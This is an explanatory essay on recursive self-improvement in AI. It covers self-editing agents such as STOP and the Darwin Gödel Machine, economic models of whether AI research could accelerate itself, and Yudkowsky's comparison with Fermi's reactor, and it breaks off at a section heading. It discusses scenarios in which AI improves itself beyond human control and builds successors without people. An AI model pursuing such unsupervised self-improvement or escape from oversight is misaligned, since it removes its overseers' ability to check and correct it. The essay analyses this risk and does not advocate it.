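# Recursive self-improvement in AI: why it is compared with nuclear risk and what outside verification it needs

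## What recursive self-improvement is

Recursive self-improvement (RSI) is a process in which an artificial intelligence (AI) system improves itself or builds a better successor, and the improved system then carries out the next round. The idea is decades old but stayed abstract and futuristic until recently, as Conitzer notes in *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (2026). AI companies have now started to pursue it, and many of the people involved wonder whether anyone should. If each round made the next one easier, AI might outgrow human control before anyone could react, which is why some people compare RSI with nuclear weapons.

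Language models, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT and Claude, store nearly everything they can do in their weights, which are billions of adjustable numbers set by training. Current systems therefore do not quite fit the picture of a program rewriting its own code that the phrase "recursive self-improvement" suggests. Engineers can write a model's architecture, the design for how numbers flow through many layers of calculation, in a fairly short program. The training program then feeds the model enormous amounts of text, has it predict what comes next, and adjusts every weight slightly to make the right continuation more likely. A later phase, post-training, turns the result into a useful assistant, partly by setting problems with checkable answers and reinforcing whatever led to correct ones. Nobody can read the weights the way a programmer reads code, and they normally stay fixed after release.

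To do more than answer questions, a model needs software around it, called a harness. The harness holds the instructions, the memory, the tools (such as a browser or a place to run code) and the loop that calls the model repeatedly until it finishes a task. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026) uses the word "agent" only for a model running in a loop with tools and memory, so a model that just answers once doesn't count. An AI that "rewrites itself" may therefore be editing its harness, which is ordinary code that it can read, or launching a training run that produces a new set of weights.

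### What a system can improve

The smallest thing a system can improve is a single answer. A model can often improve an answer by criticising its draft and revising it, but it keeps nothing from the task, so the next user gets the same model. Huxiu's *递归自我改进* (2026), a long Chinese overview of the field, therefore excludes such cases from self-improvement, which requires the system to carry something forward.

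Changes to the harness do last. The same overview describes ELITE, a system that raised its score on SWE-bench Pro, a test of software engineering, from 60.0% to 85.6% without any change to the underlying model. Changes to the weights also last. They usually come from training, but in one recent experiment models edited their own weights directly. A model with 27 billion weights gained 6.6 percentage points on mathematics problems it had not seen and kept improving for eight rounds, while smaller models either gained nothing or made themselves worse.

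A system could also improve its architecture, but AI has so far done much less of this on its own. *ZGCM-1*, a 2026 report on an openly published model for mathematics and search, includes a survey of nine of the people who built the model. They rated how independently AI agents worked on 11 kinds of development task, on a scale from one to five. Running experiments and deploying models reached level four, while designing architectures and learning algorithms reached only level two, where people specify the procedure and the AI executes it.

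The last target for improvement is the whole research process, from choosing questions and collecting data to designing experiments, running them and interpreting the results. An AI can improve this process without changing itself, and the gain appears in its successor.

### Structural and effective recursion

Liu, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *What Improves, Who Drives It*, write one round of improvement as a formula:

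*X*ₖ₊₁ = *I*ₖ(*X*ₖ ; Φₖ)

Here *X*ₖ is whatever the round changes, Φₖ is the feedback on how well it has been doing, and *I*ₖ is the "improver", the mechanism that proposes, tests, selects and applies changes. In many self-improving systems, people write *I* once and never change it, so only *X* improves. Recursion in the full sense begins when the improver is itself among the things that change. A better *X* does not guarantee a better *I*. For example, an agent may become much quicker at fixing bugs without getting any better at redesigning agents.

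In *The Last AI Built by Humans* (September 2026), Duan and colleagues separated two properties that discussions of RSI often conflate. Lu (2026) summarises the distinction in *Verification and Self-Improvement in Agentic AI*. Recursion is structural when an inherited change controls a later round of improvement. It is effective when that change also produces better successors, on comparable budgets and under independent assessment. An engineer can establish structural recursion by reading the design, but establishing effective recursion takes an experiment, because a system that rewrites its own improver may make it worse. *Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (2026) makes the same distinction for robots and ranks an inherited change of process one level below a verified gain in the improver.

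The right way to test whether an improver has itself improved is what Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion*, call a swap test. The old and new improvers get the same starting system and the same budget, and the successors they produce are compared on tasks that weren't used to select the changes. The later improver ordinarily works on a later system, so without a common start, a difference in results could come from the starting system rather than the improver. The budgets must match because almost any search does better with more computing. Chen, Zhu and Zheng audited 114 studies and found 26 that claimed a better improver. Of these, 23 reported some related comparison, but only 4 compared earlier and later improvers from identical starting points at a matched budget. For most of the published claims, the distinctively recursive part is therefore still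 unproven, though it hasn't been shown to be false.

### Four test cases

| Case | Does the change carry over? | Does it change the improver? | Are the next successors better for it? | Who decides? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engineers merge mostly AI-written code | Yes | Partly, by way of people | Hard to isolate | People, throughout |
| An agent edits its own program, weights fixed | Yes | Yes, apart from the weights | Mixed results | A program, using tests that people chose |
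| A model learns from its own outputs | Yes | Slightly; the recipe stays the same | Seldom the thing under test | A program, using a recipe that people wrote |
| An AI trains its successor and a person signs | Yes | Yes, if the successor trains the next one | Unknown without a swap test | One person, once per generation |

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that Claude, the company's AI model, wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged as of May 2026, with engineers directing and reviewing the work. Some of that code helps to build the next Claude, which will write code too. This forms a loop of sorts, but people are involved at every point that matters. Yang, a researcher interviewed by Der Spiegel (2026), denies that this is genuine recursive self-improvement (RSI), because people still choose which part of the code to improve and still have to check the result. In Yang's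 view, a truly self-improving system would need only a single instruction and would work out the rest. That seems right as a matter of definition. Anthropic's practice is automated AI research, meaning AI that does the work of AI researchers and engineers, which can speed up a laboratory a great deal without being RSI.

**An agent can edit its own program while its weights stay fixed.** The smallest example is STOP, which Zelikman and colleagues published in 2024. Its improver is a program that uses a language model to write better versions of other programs, judged by a score. The researchers then had the improver work on its own code. According to *Dalek* (2026), average performance rose from round to round when the fixed model was GPT-4 and fell when it was a weaker one. Both runs had the same recursive structure, so that structure alone is weak evidence that a system will improve.

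Later systems let the agent edit more. The Darwin Gödel Machine lets a coding agent modify its own code to produce descendants, tests each one on coding problems, and keeps an archive from which it picks the next parents. Hyperagents makes the modification procedure editable too. The most impressive run so far may be that of AIDE², a research agent. According to Huxiu's *AI是如何一步步学着改进自己的？* (2026), it worked unattended for eight days and made seven successive improvements, which also helped on unseen tasks. Yet Lu notes that the experiment did not decisively show whether AIDE²'s improved improver beats a strong baseline. *Dalek* also cites a comparison in which automatically rewriting the harness did not consistently beat giving an unchanged agent more computing per task, at equal budgets. These agents clearly meet the structural condition, but whether they meet the effective one is still open.

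**A model trained on its own outputs.** In STaR, an early method, a model writes solutions to problems, a filter keeps the good ones, and training on those produces the next model, which writes the next batch. SPIN trains a model by having it play against its own earlier versions. Absolute Zero also has the model generate its own problems, and runs code to check the answers. Such a cycle can run for many rounds without people, so it is closed in a sense that a loop including Anthropic's engineers is not. The improved model supplies better material for the next round, but the rule that turns material into weights stays fixed. *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (2026) tests for recursion by whether a retained change alters how the next improvement comes about, and classes repeated updating under a fixed rule as ordinary learning. This case comes close to RSI because the model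 is itself one part of the improver, but it falls short by that standard, which shows that removing people from a loop does not by itself make it recursive.

An AI could run the whole training of its successor, with a human signing off at the end. Nobody has publicly shown this in full, but researchers have tested pieces of it. *Singularity-Bench* (2026) measures whether agents can take responsibility for AI development from end to end, and reports that Claude Opus 5.5 matched or outperformed mature systems built by people. In *RSI Arena* (2026), ten frontier models each had six days and the same budget to post-train the same base model. Human users then judged the resulting models, and the one with the best score on a mathematics exam came eighth. The systems built in these two tests did not go on to build the next generation.

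If it did, the case would have the full recursive structure, even with the signature. It would not strictly be a closed loop, because a person still makes one decision. Chen, Wang and Qu use the term "human-on-the-loop" for this arrangement, in which the improvement signal is automatic and people audit the outcome and control deployment. How useful the signature is depends on what the signer can find out and whether they can really refuse. If they approve whatever arrives, the loop is closed in practice. The signature also doesn't show that the recursion is effective, because the successor could be an excellent product but mediocre at building AI.

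### From Good to the companies

In 1965 I. J. Good, a mathematician who had worked with Alan Turing, wrote that a machine better than people at every intellectual activity would also be better at designing machines, and that an "intelligence explosion" would follow. Good did not use the term "recursive self-improvement", which *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) credits to Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk. Yudkowsky developed the idea in 2001 and 2007 around a "seed AI", a modest first system able to improve itself. His definition required the system to expand its capacity to improve, not just perform better at its tasks. In the same years Jürgen Schmidhuber described the Gödel machine, a program that may rewrite any part of itself once it has proved that the change is beneficial.

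These authors mostly had in mind a single program improving itself, while AI companies in 2026 mean something closer to a laboratory that needs fewer and fewer people. In an essay, Anthropic defines RSI as an AI system capable of "fully autonomously designing and developing its own successor", and says that it is not there yet and does not think the outcome is inevitable. According to *RSI Is the New AGI*, that essay set off the phrase's sudden spread on social media. OpenAI later published an "RSI Index" with its model GPT-5.6, a score for tasks such as debugging research systems and running machine-learning experiments. Huxiu's article on AIDE² points out that this measures skill at research work, but not whether an improved system is better at improving the next one. *China's self-improving AI advances towards AGI* (Li, 2026) reports that Tang Jie, a co-founder of the Chinese developer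 Z.ai, calls RSI a critical pathway to artificial general intelligence (AGI).

*What do people mean by "recursive self-improvement"?* calls the two senses "easy" and "hard" RSI, though "easy" is relative. In easy RSI, AI systems replace human researchers and develop other, better AI systems. In hard RSI, an AI changes more than its own weights, for instance by swapping parts of its architecture, and keeps its memories and goals. Almost all the current news concerns the easy kind.

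### What the "self" refers to

In *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Eryk Salvaggio (2026) sees a confusion that goes beyond the phrase's two senses to what the "self" is. Any loop of improvement needs a signal that distinguishes better results from worse ones, and Salvaggio, drawing on Chen, Wang and Qu, notes that every such loop amounts to a claim that some signal can stand in for human judgment. For code and mathematics, tests and answer keys serve as that signal. But something has to generate the signal and change it when it stops being useful, and Salvaggio argues that no model can yet do this equally well across the different layers of its own system. On this view, an apparently self-improving machine is a machine plus a set of automated substitutes for human judgment, each installed for a particular task.

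Salvaggio adds that today's agents are many copies produced by the same training, so a closed system of them would lack variety and converge, like a microphone picking up its own loudspeaker. An experiment from the summer of 2026 supports this. Researchers gave agents the questions behind unpublished human papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, and asked the papers' authors to grade the results. The agents handled the engineering but failed at most of the rest. They did not take in feedback, and they kept pursuing approaches that had clearly stopped producing results.

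A defender can reply that the word "self" describes only the structure of the process. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) says in a footnote that it means only that the process refers back to itself, and that "auto-improvement" would do as well. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) likewise allows the process to run through agents, people, automated evaluators and computing infrastructure together, with no single AI rewriting itself. The swap test doesn't require a self either, since it needs only two improvers, one starting point and a budget.

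I find this answer adequate for the word and less so for the worry behind it.

If the system being improved includes the engineers who choose its goals and tests, the "self" in recursive self-improvement (RSI) is a company. Companies have long used their own products to improve themselves; chip designers, for example, work on computers that contain earlier chips. Anyone who claims more than that has to say which jobs the AI now does and which people still do. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* likewise requires any claim of autonomous RSI to specify the degree and location of human involvement. The NeurIPS experiment is evidence about this division of work but doesn't affect the concept of RSI. One generation of agents failed at the judgment that research needs, which Anthropic also identifies as the remaining gap, but a later generation may do better.

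## The argument that self-improvement could escalate quickly

I. J. Good thought that once a machine could design better machines than people can, there would "unquestionably be an intelligence explosion". He was too certain, because each design problem might be harder than the last by more than the designer has improved, or the designer might spend most of its time waiting for hardware. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) make both objections in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*. They avoid RSI as a technical term and instead ask whether there would be "self-sustaining acceleration", meaning that progress in AI would keep speeding up even if the supply of human researchers and computing hardware stopped growing.

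With the missing steps filled in, the argument has four premises.

1. AI can do the work of designing AI.
2. A better AI does that work better or faster.
3. The gain from each round outweighs the growing difficulty of the next.
4. Nothing outside the software limits the pace.

Someone can accept the first two and still expect no explosion. In that case, AI would speed up AI research, perhaps by a lot, but the speed-up would level off or fade.

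### Whether AI can do the research

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) divides AI research into four activities: finding ideas and choosing among them, designing experiments (which includes writing the code and preparing the data), running them, and analysing the results. Coding agents have become much better at designing experiments. There is less evidence on how well AI finds and chooses ideas, because most benchmarks test software engineering and leave out the choice of what to work on. Researchers call the ability to choose well "taste", and sceptics often say AI lacks it.

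*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measured how well a model chooses experiments and learns from the results when given a fixed problem, which is one part of taste. It tested 20 models released between 2023 and 2026 on eight problems, such as selecting data to train a language model or making a model resist hostile prompts. The model being tested described each experiment in words, and a second AI, the same one in every run, wrote the code, ran it on a single H100 (a chip common in AI data centres) and reported the score. Each run ended after 40 hours of chip time or 120 hours of elapsed time. Twenty-four human experts, at least two per problem, worked under the same limits with the same coding AI, and the best human attempt at each problem became the standard.

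Jaffe and Sherburn score a model by how much computing it saves compared with an expert. If the expert needs 20 hours of chip time to reach a given score and the model needs 10, the model's "compute multiplier" is 2. Claude Opus 5.5 averaged 2.3, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.15 to 4.37, and cost $282 a run, compared with $9,123 for an expert. Since December 2025, the multiplier of the best models has doubled about every three months, compared with every 14 months before that. Final scores relative to the expert's have doubled every 14.6 months since 2023, with no sign of acceleration. Both trends can hold at once because a model that matches the expert in half the time may improve its score only a little in the remaining hours.

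Each of these problems had a fast and reliable score, which frontier research seldom offers. When Jaffe and Sherburn withheld the scoring method on four of them, Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54. With so few problems, the drop wasn't statistically significant, and the comparison put the model at a disadvantage because the experts had seen their scores. The models also lacked some good research habits. In the strongest human runs, the experts first measured how much the score varied between repeats of the same experiment, and later ignored any improvement smaller than that. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to check. Neither the experts nor the models had to choose a problem. *rTaste* (2026) had models propose small experiments inspired by recent papers, and it treats even this as a different capability from proposing new research.

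Another question is how original AI agents' work is. Researchers often complain that agents pick only the low-hanging fruit. Cunningham and Shetty (2026) examine this complaint in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, comparing an agent improving an algorithm to a robot in an orchard. TasteVal gives the complaint some support. Jaffe and Sherburn had an AI sort 540 of the models' final submissions by whether each one tuned a known recipe, combined published components, modified a component or invented a new one. It found no inventions, either in those submissions or in about 1,600 further experiments from the best runs. But the human experts' submissions were 20% tuned, 72% combined and 8% modified, with no inventions either. Forty hours on one chip may be too little for anyone to invent much, in which case the result is weak evidence of a limit specific to models.

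So the first premise looks true of designing experiments on a stated problem and learning from them, but there is hardly any evidence on whether it is true of choosing the problem.

### When AI speeds up only part of the work

The second premise seems the safest of the four. On TasteVal, GPT-4 had a multiplier of 0.03, so the best models have become roughly 85 times as efficient at choosing experiments in a little over three years. Yet a large gain on part of the work can be a small gain on the whole. Gene Amdahl, a computer designer, made this point in 1967 about machines that run part of a program faster. If a fraction *p* of the work goes *s* times as fast and the rest doesn't change, the whole goes faster by a factor of

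1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

Suppose 80% of a research project's time goes on work that AI makes ten times as fast, and 20% on work that AI doesn't affect. The project now takes 0.2 + 0.08 = 0.28 of the original time, so research goes about 3.6 times as fast. Even if AI did its share instantly, research would go only five times as fast. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, starts from the overall speedup instead and argues that if progress at Anthropic has doubled in speed, as the evaluation organisation METR found, AI must have sped up the researchers themselves by much more than a factor of two.

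The same thing can happen inside AI software. Cunningham and colleagues consider a system that depends on two processes whose computing costs add up, where AI can improve only one of them. Overall efficiency *A* then follows from the efficiency of each:

1/A = 1/A₁ + 1/A₂

If AI keeps raising A₂ while A₁ stays fixed, progress is fast at first. It then slows, because the first process comes to account for nearly all the cost and further improvements to the second achieve almost nothing. Cunningham and colleagues call this pattern a growth spurt. They expect AI to help most where checking a result takes few resources, as in making a finished model run faster. They expect it to help less with designing architectures, where the developers of ZGCM-1 also rated their agents least independent.

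But Amdahl's law treats *p* as fixed, and AI companies are working to raise it. If later models take over tasks until people do only 1% of the work, the ceiling rises from fivefold to a hundredfold. The law limits how much one generation of AI can speed up research, but it limits a whole series of generations only if AI remains unable to do some necessary task.

### The mathematics of compounding

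Ideas get harder to find as a field uses up the easy ones. In industries from agriculture to semiconductors, steady progress has required ever more research effort. AI has the same problem, but progress in AI can also provide more researchers, in the form of AI systems. In the simplest model, which effect is stronger depends on a single number.

Let *A* be software efficiency. When *A* doubles, a developer needs half as much computing to reach the same capability. Let *I* be the total research effort to date. Then

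A = I^r

where *r*, the returns to research, is the number of times *A* doubles when *I* doubles once. To double *A*, researchers have to multiply *I* by 2^(1/r), so each doubling takes 2^(1/r) times as much research as the one before. At r = 1 that is twice as much, at r = 2 about 1.4 times, and at r = 0.7 about 2.7 times.

Now let AI do the research. More efficient software lets the same chips run more AI researchers, or better ones, so research effort builds up at a rate proportional to *A*:

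dI/dt = cA

with *c* a constant. At every stage of a doubling, *A* is twice what it was at the same stage of the previous doubling, and research therefore accumulates twice as fast. The new doubling needs 2^(1/r) times the research and gets it at twice the speed, so it takes

2^(1/r) / 2 = 2^(1/r − 1)

times as long. If *r* is above 1, this ratio is below 1 and each doubling comes sooner than the last. If *r* is below 1, each takes longer, much as a nuclear chain reaction either grows or dies out. Here is how the numbers run when the first doubling takes 12 months.

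| | r = 2 | r = 1 | r = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length of each doubling relative to the last | 0.71 | 1 | 1.35 |
| Second doubling | 8.5 months | 12 months | 16 months |
| Third doubling | 6 months | 12 months | 22 months |
| Tenth doubling | 16 days | 12 months | 14.5 years |
| First ten doublings together | 40 months | 10 years | 53 years |

Ten doublings multiply efficiency by about a thousand. For comparison, Cunningham and colleagues estimate that the computing needed to match GPT-2, a language model from 2019, fell by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026.

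At r = 2, the doubling times shrink so quickly that their total is finite. The series 12 + 8.5 + 6 + 4.2 + … adds up to 12 / (1 − 0.71), or about 41 months. The formula makes *A* infinite at that point, which can't happen in reality, so the equations must stop describing the world before month 41. The twentieth doubling would have to take about 12 hours, whereas training a large model takes weeks or months. Chips perform a finite number of operations per second, and some work can't be done with fewer operations than it already takes. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of low-level code that already uses a chip at 50% of its capacity, which can become at most twice as efficient. The value of *r* could also change, and if it fell below 1 after five doublings, the process would begin to slow.

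The practical effect depends on how many doublings happen before a limit takes hold. Growth that stopped after ten doublings would still be a thousandfold gain in a little over three years, even though the formula gives infinite growth.

*A* measures the efficiency of software. Cunningham and colleagues separate the narrow abilities that improve algorithms from the broad ones that matter to the rest of the economy, and the loop needs only the narrow ones. AI could therefore improve quickly at programming and mathematics, where answers are easy to check, and much more slowly at messier work. Such an acceleration would meet the mathematical condition but would not quite be what Good had in mind.

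### What researchers know about r

Davidson and Eth (2025) asked whether improvements to AI software could sustain themselves on a fixed stock of chips. They, and Erdil and colleagues before them, studied past software progress. According to Cunningham and colleagues, both found that earlier progress doesn't help later progress enough to produce acceleration on its own. Any acceleration has to come from an additional feedback loop, in which better software means more or better AI researchers.

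With that loop included, *r* has to exceed 1. Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, estimated *r* for computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models. Much of the probability lay above 1, but the ranges were very wide and extended below it. They also found serious problems with the data, since nobody has good records of how much research went into these fields or how much progress it produced.

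Cunningham and colleagues estimate *r* by dividing the growth rate of software efficiency by the growth rate of research effort, a shortcut that works when growth is steady. They assume that efficiency and effort have both tripled each year, which gives an *r* of 1. That is exactly on the threshold between a slowdown and an explosion, but little should be read into it. They also list estimates of efficiency growth that range from 2.5-fold a year (for the first phase of training, at the largest scale) to tenfold a year (for the whole process). If research effort still triples each year, the low estimate gives an *r* of about 0.8, which leads to a slowdown, and the high one gives about 2.1, which leads to an explosion.

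Research effort is also hard to measure. AI companies publish almost nothing about what they spend on running AI systems as researchers, and the amount is changing fast. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing devoted to internal AI coding had grown 100-fold in six months. If total effort is now growing faster than threefold a year, the same progress in software implies a lower *r*.

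### Experiments need hardware

The equations so far treat AI researchers as the only input to research, so research speeds up in proportion to *A*. But researchers also need chips to test their ideas. More efficient software reduces the compute needed for any given experiment, but it also makes the best models more capable, and the experiments that matter may need more compute as those models improve.

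Suppose, then, that the speed of research grows only as A^a, with *a* somewhere between 0 and 1. A doubling of *A* now multiplies the speed of research by 2^a instead of 2, and the ratio between successive doublings becomes

2^(1/r) / 2^a = 2^(1/r − a)

If *r* is again 2, which earlier gave an explosion within 41 months, but *a* is 0.5, the exponent is 0.5 − 0.5 = 0 and the ratio is 1. Every doubling then takes 12 months, so growth is steady rather than explosive. Growth now accelerates only if *r* × *a* exceeds 1.

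The value of *a* depends on how well thinking can replace experiments. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, or how readily a producer swaps one input for another when their relative prices change. If the elasticity between research labour and computing is above 1, AI researchers can make up for scarce chips by choosing experiments more carefully, and *a* rises towards 1 as the number of researchers grows. If it is below 1, chips become the bottleneck and *a* falls towards 0 as the number grows. If it is exactly 1, *a* equals labour's share of research costs, so an even split between labour and computing gives the example's value of *a* = 0.5.

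*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) estimates the elasticity of substitution between computing and researchers from how far OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek shifted from people to chips between 2014 and 2024, as computing became much cheaper relative to researchers' salaries. The estimate was 2.58, which makes the two good substitutes. A second version replaces computing with the number of experiments a company can run at close to the size of its largest models. Those models grew so fast that such experiments became more expensive relative to salaries, yet the companies spent a larger share on them. This version gave an elasticity of −0.10, statistically indistinguishable from zero, which would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments to run.

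So the same 27 data points, one for each company in each year, support opposite conclusions. Whitfill and Wu don't claim to know which version is right. The second version also depends on a doubtful assumption. Lacking better data, they assumed that every company always used a third as much computing for research as for training, a ratio reported for OpenAI in 2024. Cunningham and colleagues cite a later estimate that about 90% of OpenAI's research and development computing that year went to experiments and 10% to final training runs. The two figures may be based on different definitions of research, but Whitfill and Wu warn that the second version could be badly wrong if the ratio changed over time.

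TasteVal bears on this more directly because its compute multiplier measures how much experimenting a good choice can save. Jaffe and Sherburn also ran Opus 5.0 in a set-up that made it keep thinking between experiments instead of sitting idle. It then began writing down numerical predictions before each experiment and setting conditions for stopping early. It became 1.38 times as efficient with chip time but cost 53% more to run. The confidence interval runs from 0.86 to 2.18, so there may be no gain. If the gain is real, it shows that extra thinking can replace some chip time, though at a modest rate.

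### Putting r and a together

Cunningham and colleagues combine these pieces into a rough test of whether acceleration is already sustaining itself. They measure capability on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which merges many benchmarks into one scale. By their figures, doubling software efficiency adds about 4.5 points. With r = 1, the loop sustains itself if each extra point increases research effort by at least 15%. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point above Opus 4.7, so to meet that threshold, switching from 4.7 to 4.8 would have to make Anthropic's research as a whole at least 15% more productive.

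The actual figure seems to have been lower. Anthropic's engineers estimated that Claude had made them four times as productive, and over roughly the same period the company's models gained 16 points, which works out at a 9% rise in productivity per point. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is too high, and people's labour is only part of research. In the notation used here, 9% per point means an *a* of about 0.56. If the supply of people and chips stopped growing, each doubling would take about 35% longer than the last, as in the r = 0.7 column of the table.

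That result is uncertain. The 9% is an average over more than a year, and Cunningham and colleagues expect the value of an extra point to be rising. The threshold also depends on how fast software efficiency and research effort are growing. If software efficiency is growing tenfold a year instead of threefold, so that *r* is about 2.1, the threshold falls from 15% a point to about 7%, which is below the 9%. Faster growth in research effort would raise the threshold again.

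Jaffe and Sherburn add another way that better AI could speed up AI research. Cunningham and colleagues count better AI only as more research labour, but an AI with better taste also gets more out of each hour of chip time. On TasteVal, the compute multiplier has lately doubled with every 4.6 points on the index. A doubling of software efficiency is worth 4.5 points, which implies that it also nearly doubles the discoveries possible with existing chips. The hardware bottleneck would then ease nearly as fast as the software improved.

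That holds only if the trend, which is less than a year old, continues and carries over from problems on one chip to research on thousands. AI also has to direct all the experiments, with no research money going to people. Under those conditions, Jaffe and Sherburn find that progress would sustain itself across most of the range of values that Cunningham and colleagues consider plausible. If a third of the money still goes to human researchers, progress would sustain itself only in the upper half of that range, and not at all once experiments take more than about 30% of spending. When Jaffe and Sherburn put their trend into a forecasting model from the AI Futures Project, a group that studies AI timelines, the chance that better taste alone would make successive doublings come faster rose from 51% to 88%. They call this a naive extrapolation, which seems right, but it shows how much the forecasts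 depend on a quantity that forecasters had previously set by judgment.

### Other limits outside the software

Experiments aren't the only thing that needs chips. Cunningham and colleagues discuss evidence from Gundlach and colleagues (2025) that better algorithms have helped large training runs much more than small ones. In an extreme version, capability *C* depends on software efficiency *A* and training compute *T* like this:

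C = min(A, T) × T

While *A* is smaller than *T*, better software raises capability in proportion. Once *A* passes *T*, further increases add nothing, and capability stays at T² until someone builds more hardware. An AI that discovered better algorithms would then have to wait for more data centres before it benefited from them. Nobody thinks the real relationship is this extreme, but a milder form of it would weaken every loop described above.

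Data may be another limit. The researcher Beren Millidge argues that most apparent progress in algorithms is really progress in data, including the expensive data that companies buy for post-training. If so, the pace of self-improvement depends partly on how fast people can produce more data, though AI may be able to help with that too.

The stock of chips can also grow. Better AI earns more revenue, which pays for more chips and data, which produce better AI. Cunningham and colleagues find that this loop could help sustain an acceleration that software alone could not. It is slower than the software loop because it depends on construction and finance, and people can obstruct it. Local opposition stopped at least 20 American data centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

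### Where the disagreement lies

Forecasters seem readier to accept the first two premises than the last two. In May 2026 Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, gave a 60% chance that by the end of 2028 some AI system could build its own successor without people. In a study that METR published in August 2025, the median expert gave a 20% chance that the growth rate of effective compute (hardware and software efficiency together) would triple by 2029. Superforecasters, who have a strong record of prediction, gave 8%. These forecasts came from different people answering different questions nine months apart, but a person can consistently expect automated AI research and doubt that it would lead to an explosion.

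The third premise is uncertain, but only within a fairly narrow range. Most estimates of *r* are not very far from 1, and even a generous value of 2 would require an *a* above 0.5 for an explosion. The fourth premise is more uncertain. The two estimates from Whitfill and Wu imply that *a* could end up close to 1 or close to 0, and if it is close to 0, no plausible *r* produces an explosion. Cunningham and Whitfill, who co-wrote *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, say in a note about the paper published by METR (2026) that the most uncertain relationship is the one between more capable models and faster progress in algorithms. That relationship covers both the second and fourth premises, but hardly anyone disputes that better models help with research. Most of the disagreement about an intelligence explosion is over how much they can help when the number of chips stays the same.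 Cunningham and Whitfill also list the possible bottlenecks, including data and computing, find the evidence for none of them overwhelming, and say that a long and rapid acceleration cannot be ruled out.

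## The comparison with nuclear weapons

People who compare RSI with nuclear weapons may mean any of four things. Some mean that self-improvement, like nuclear fission, could have a threshold beyond which it sustains itself. Others mean that it could do as much harm as nuclear war. Strategists mean that a country might fear a rival will get there first and act on that fear. And some mean that a mistake would be permanent. These claims need different evidence, and any of them could be true while the others are false.

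### The chain reaction

When a uranium atom splits, it releases neutrons, and a neutron that strikes another uranium atom can split it too. The neutron multiplication factor, *k*, is the average number of new neutrons each neutron leads to. If *k* is 0.9, a thousand neutrons lead to 900, then 810, and the reaction dies out. If *k* is 1.1, they lead to 1,100, then 1,210, and the number keeps growing.

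A pile of uranium also has a trickle of fresh neutrons, because some atoms split on their own. Below *k* = 1, each fresh neutron leads to a total of 1 / (1 − *k*) neutrons, counting itself. That makes 10 at *k* = 0.9, 100 at *k* = 0.99 and 1,000 at *k* = 0.999. So when *k* rises but stays below 1, the radiation climbs for a while and then settles at a higher level. Above *k* = 1, the radiation keeps doubling until something lowers *k*.

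*Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky, 2013) introduces the problem of self-improving AI with the example of the first nuclear reactor. Enrico Fermi's team built the reactor from uranium and graphite bricks in a rackets court at the University of Chicago. Fermi had calculated that the chain reaction would become self-sustaining between the 56th and 57th layers, so the team inserted rods covered with cadmium, which absorbs neutrons, as they added the 57th. On 2 December 1942 they drew out a rod six inches at a time, and after each step the radiation rose and levelled off. Fermi then ordered the rod drawn out another twelve inches and correctly predicted that this time the radiation would keep climbing. It doubled every two minutes for 28 minutes, a rise of about 16,000-fold, before the team shut the reactor down.

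At that point *k* was only 1.0006. At 0.06% growth a round, the radiation takes about 1,155 rounds to double. Those rounds took as long as two minutes because about 0.6% of the neutrons emerge late, from the decay of fission products. The "prompt" neutrons, which emerge at once, had a *k* of only 0.9946 and could not have kept the reaction going by themselves. If they alone had reached 1.0006, the radiation would have doubled every tenth of a second, too fast for anyone to push a rod back in. In a nuclear explosion, *k* might be about 2.3.

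For AI, Yudkowsky replaces *k* with the return on "cognitive reinvestment", or how much further improvement an AI gets by applying its improved abilities to itself. If the return is low, the result is a "fizzle", because each gain takes exponentially more computing than the last. A return slightly above the threshold gives "combustion", like the growth of the world economy, in which inventions have long led to further inventions at a fairly steady rate. A high and quick return gives an explosion. Human evolution provides one argument for that case. The step from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* did not take ten times as long as the step from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*, so intelligence may not become exponentially harder to improve. Slow work outside the software, such as building chip factories, corresponds to the late neutrons. An AI that could improve greatly without waiting for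 a factory would resemble a pile that had passed the prompt threshold.

Yudkowsky says in a footnote that he isn't arguing by analogy and chose Fermi's reactor as a simple process to start from. The mathematics doesn't match exactly either. Above k = 1, every doubling in a reactor takes the same time, which corresponds to returns to research of r = 1 on a fixed stock of chips. With *r* above 1, each doubling would come sooner than the last. Below their thresholds, a reactor levels off, while AI would keep improving, but more and more slowly.

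The larger difference is that Fermi's team could measure how close *k* was to 1, because the level at which the radiation settled after each step depended on 1 / (1 − *k*). The value of *k* was also stable, since it depended on bricks and rods that stayed where the team had put them. Nobody has an instrument that measures *r* for AI research. Estimates of *r* fall on both sides of 1, and the true value could change. Yudkowsky accepts that nobody should expect predictions as exact as Fermi's, and hopes only to learn whether AI can cross the threshold at all.

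In the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares take this ignorance as a reason for alarm. An online supplement, *The Tale of Chicago Pile-1*, points out that the reactor stood in a major city without a containment building, and that recruits awaiting military service stacked the bricks. Fermi's understanding kept Chicago safe. But even good understanding can fail. The Castle Bravo bomb test had three times the expected yield because its designers thought that one form of lithium in it was inert. In response to the objection that every such process reaches a limit, the supplement notes that a bullet also has a maximum speed and can still go through someone.

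That is a good answer to the argument from limits, but the supplement also treats disagreement over where the threshold lies as grounds for more worry. This follows if there is independent reason to believe that a threshold is within reach. Fermi had such a reason in the physics of fission, but whether AI has a threshold within reach is part of what researchers dispute.

### The scale of harm

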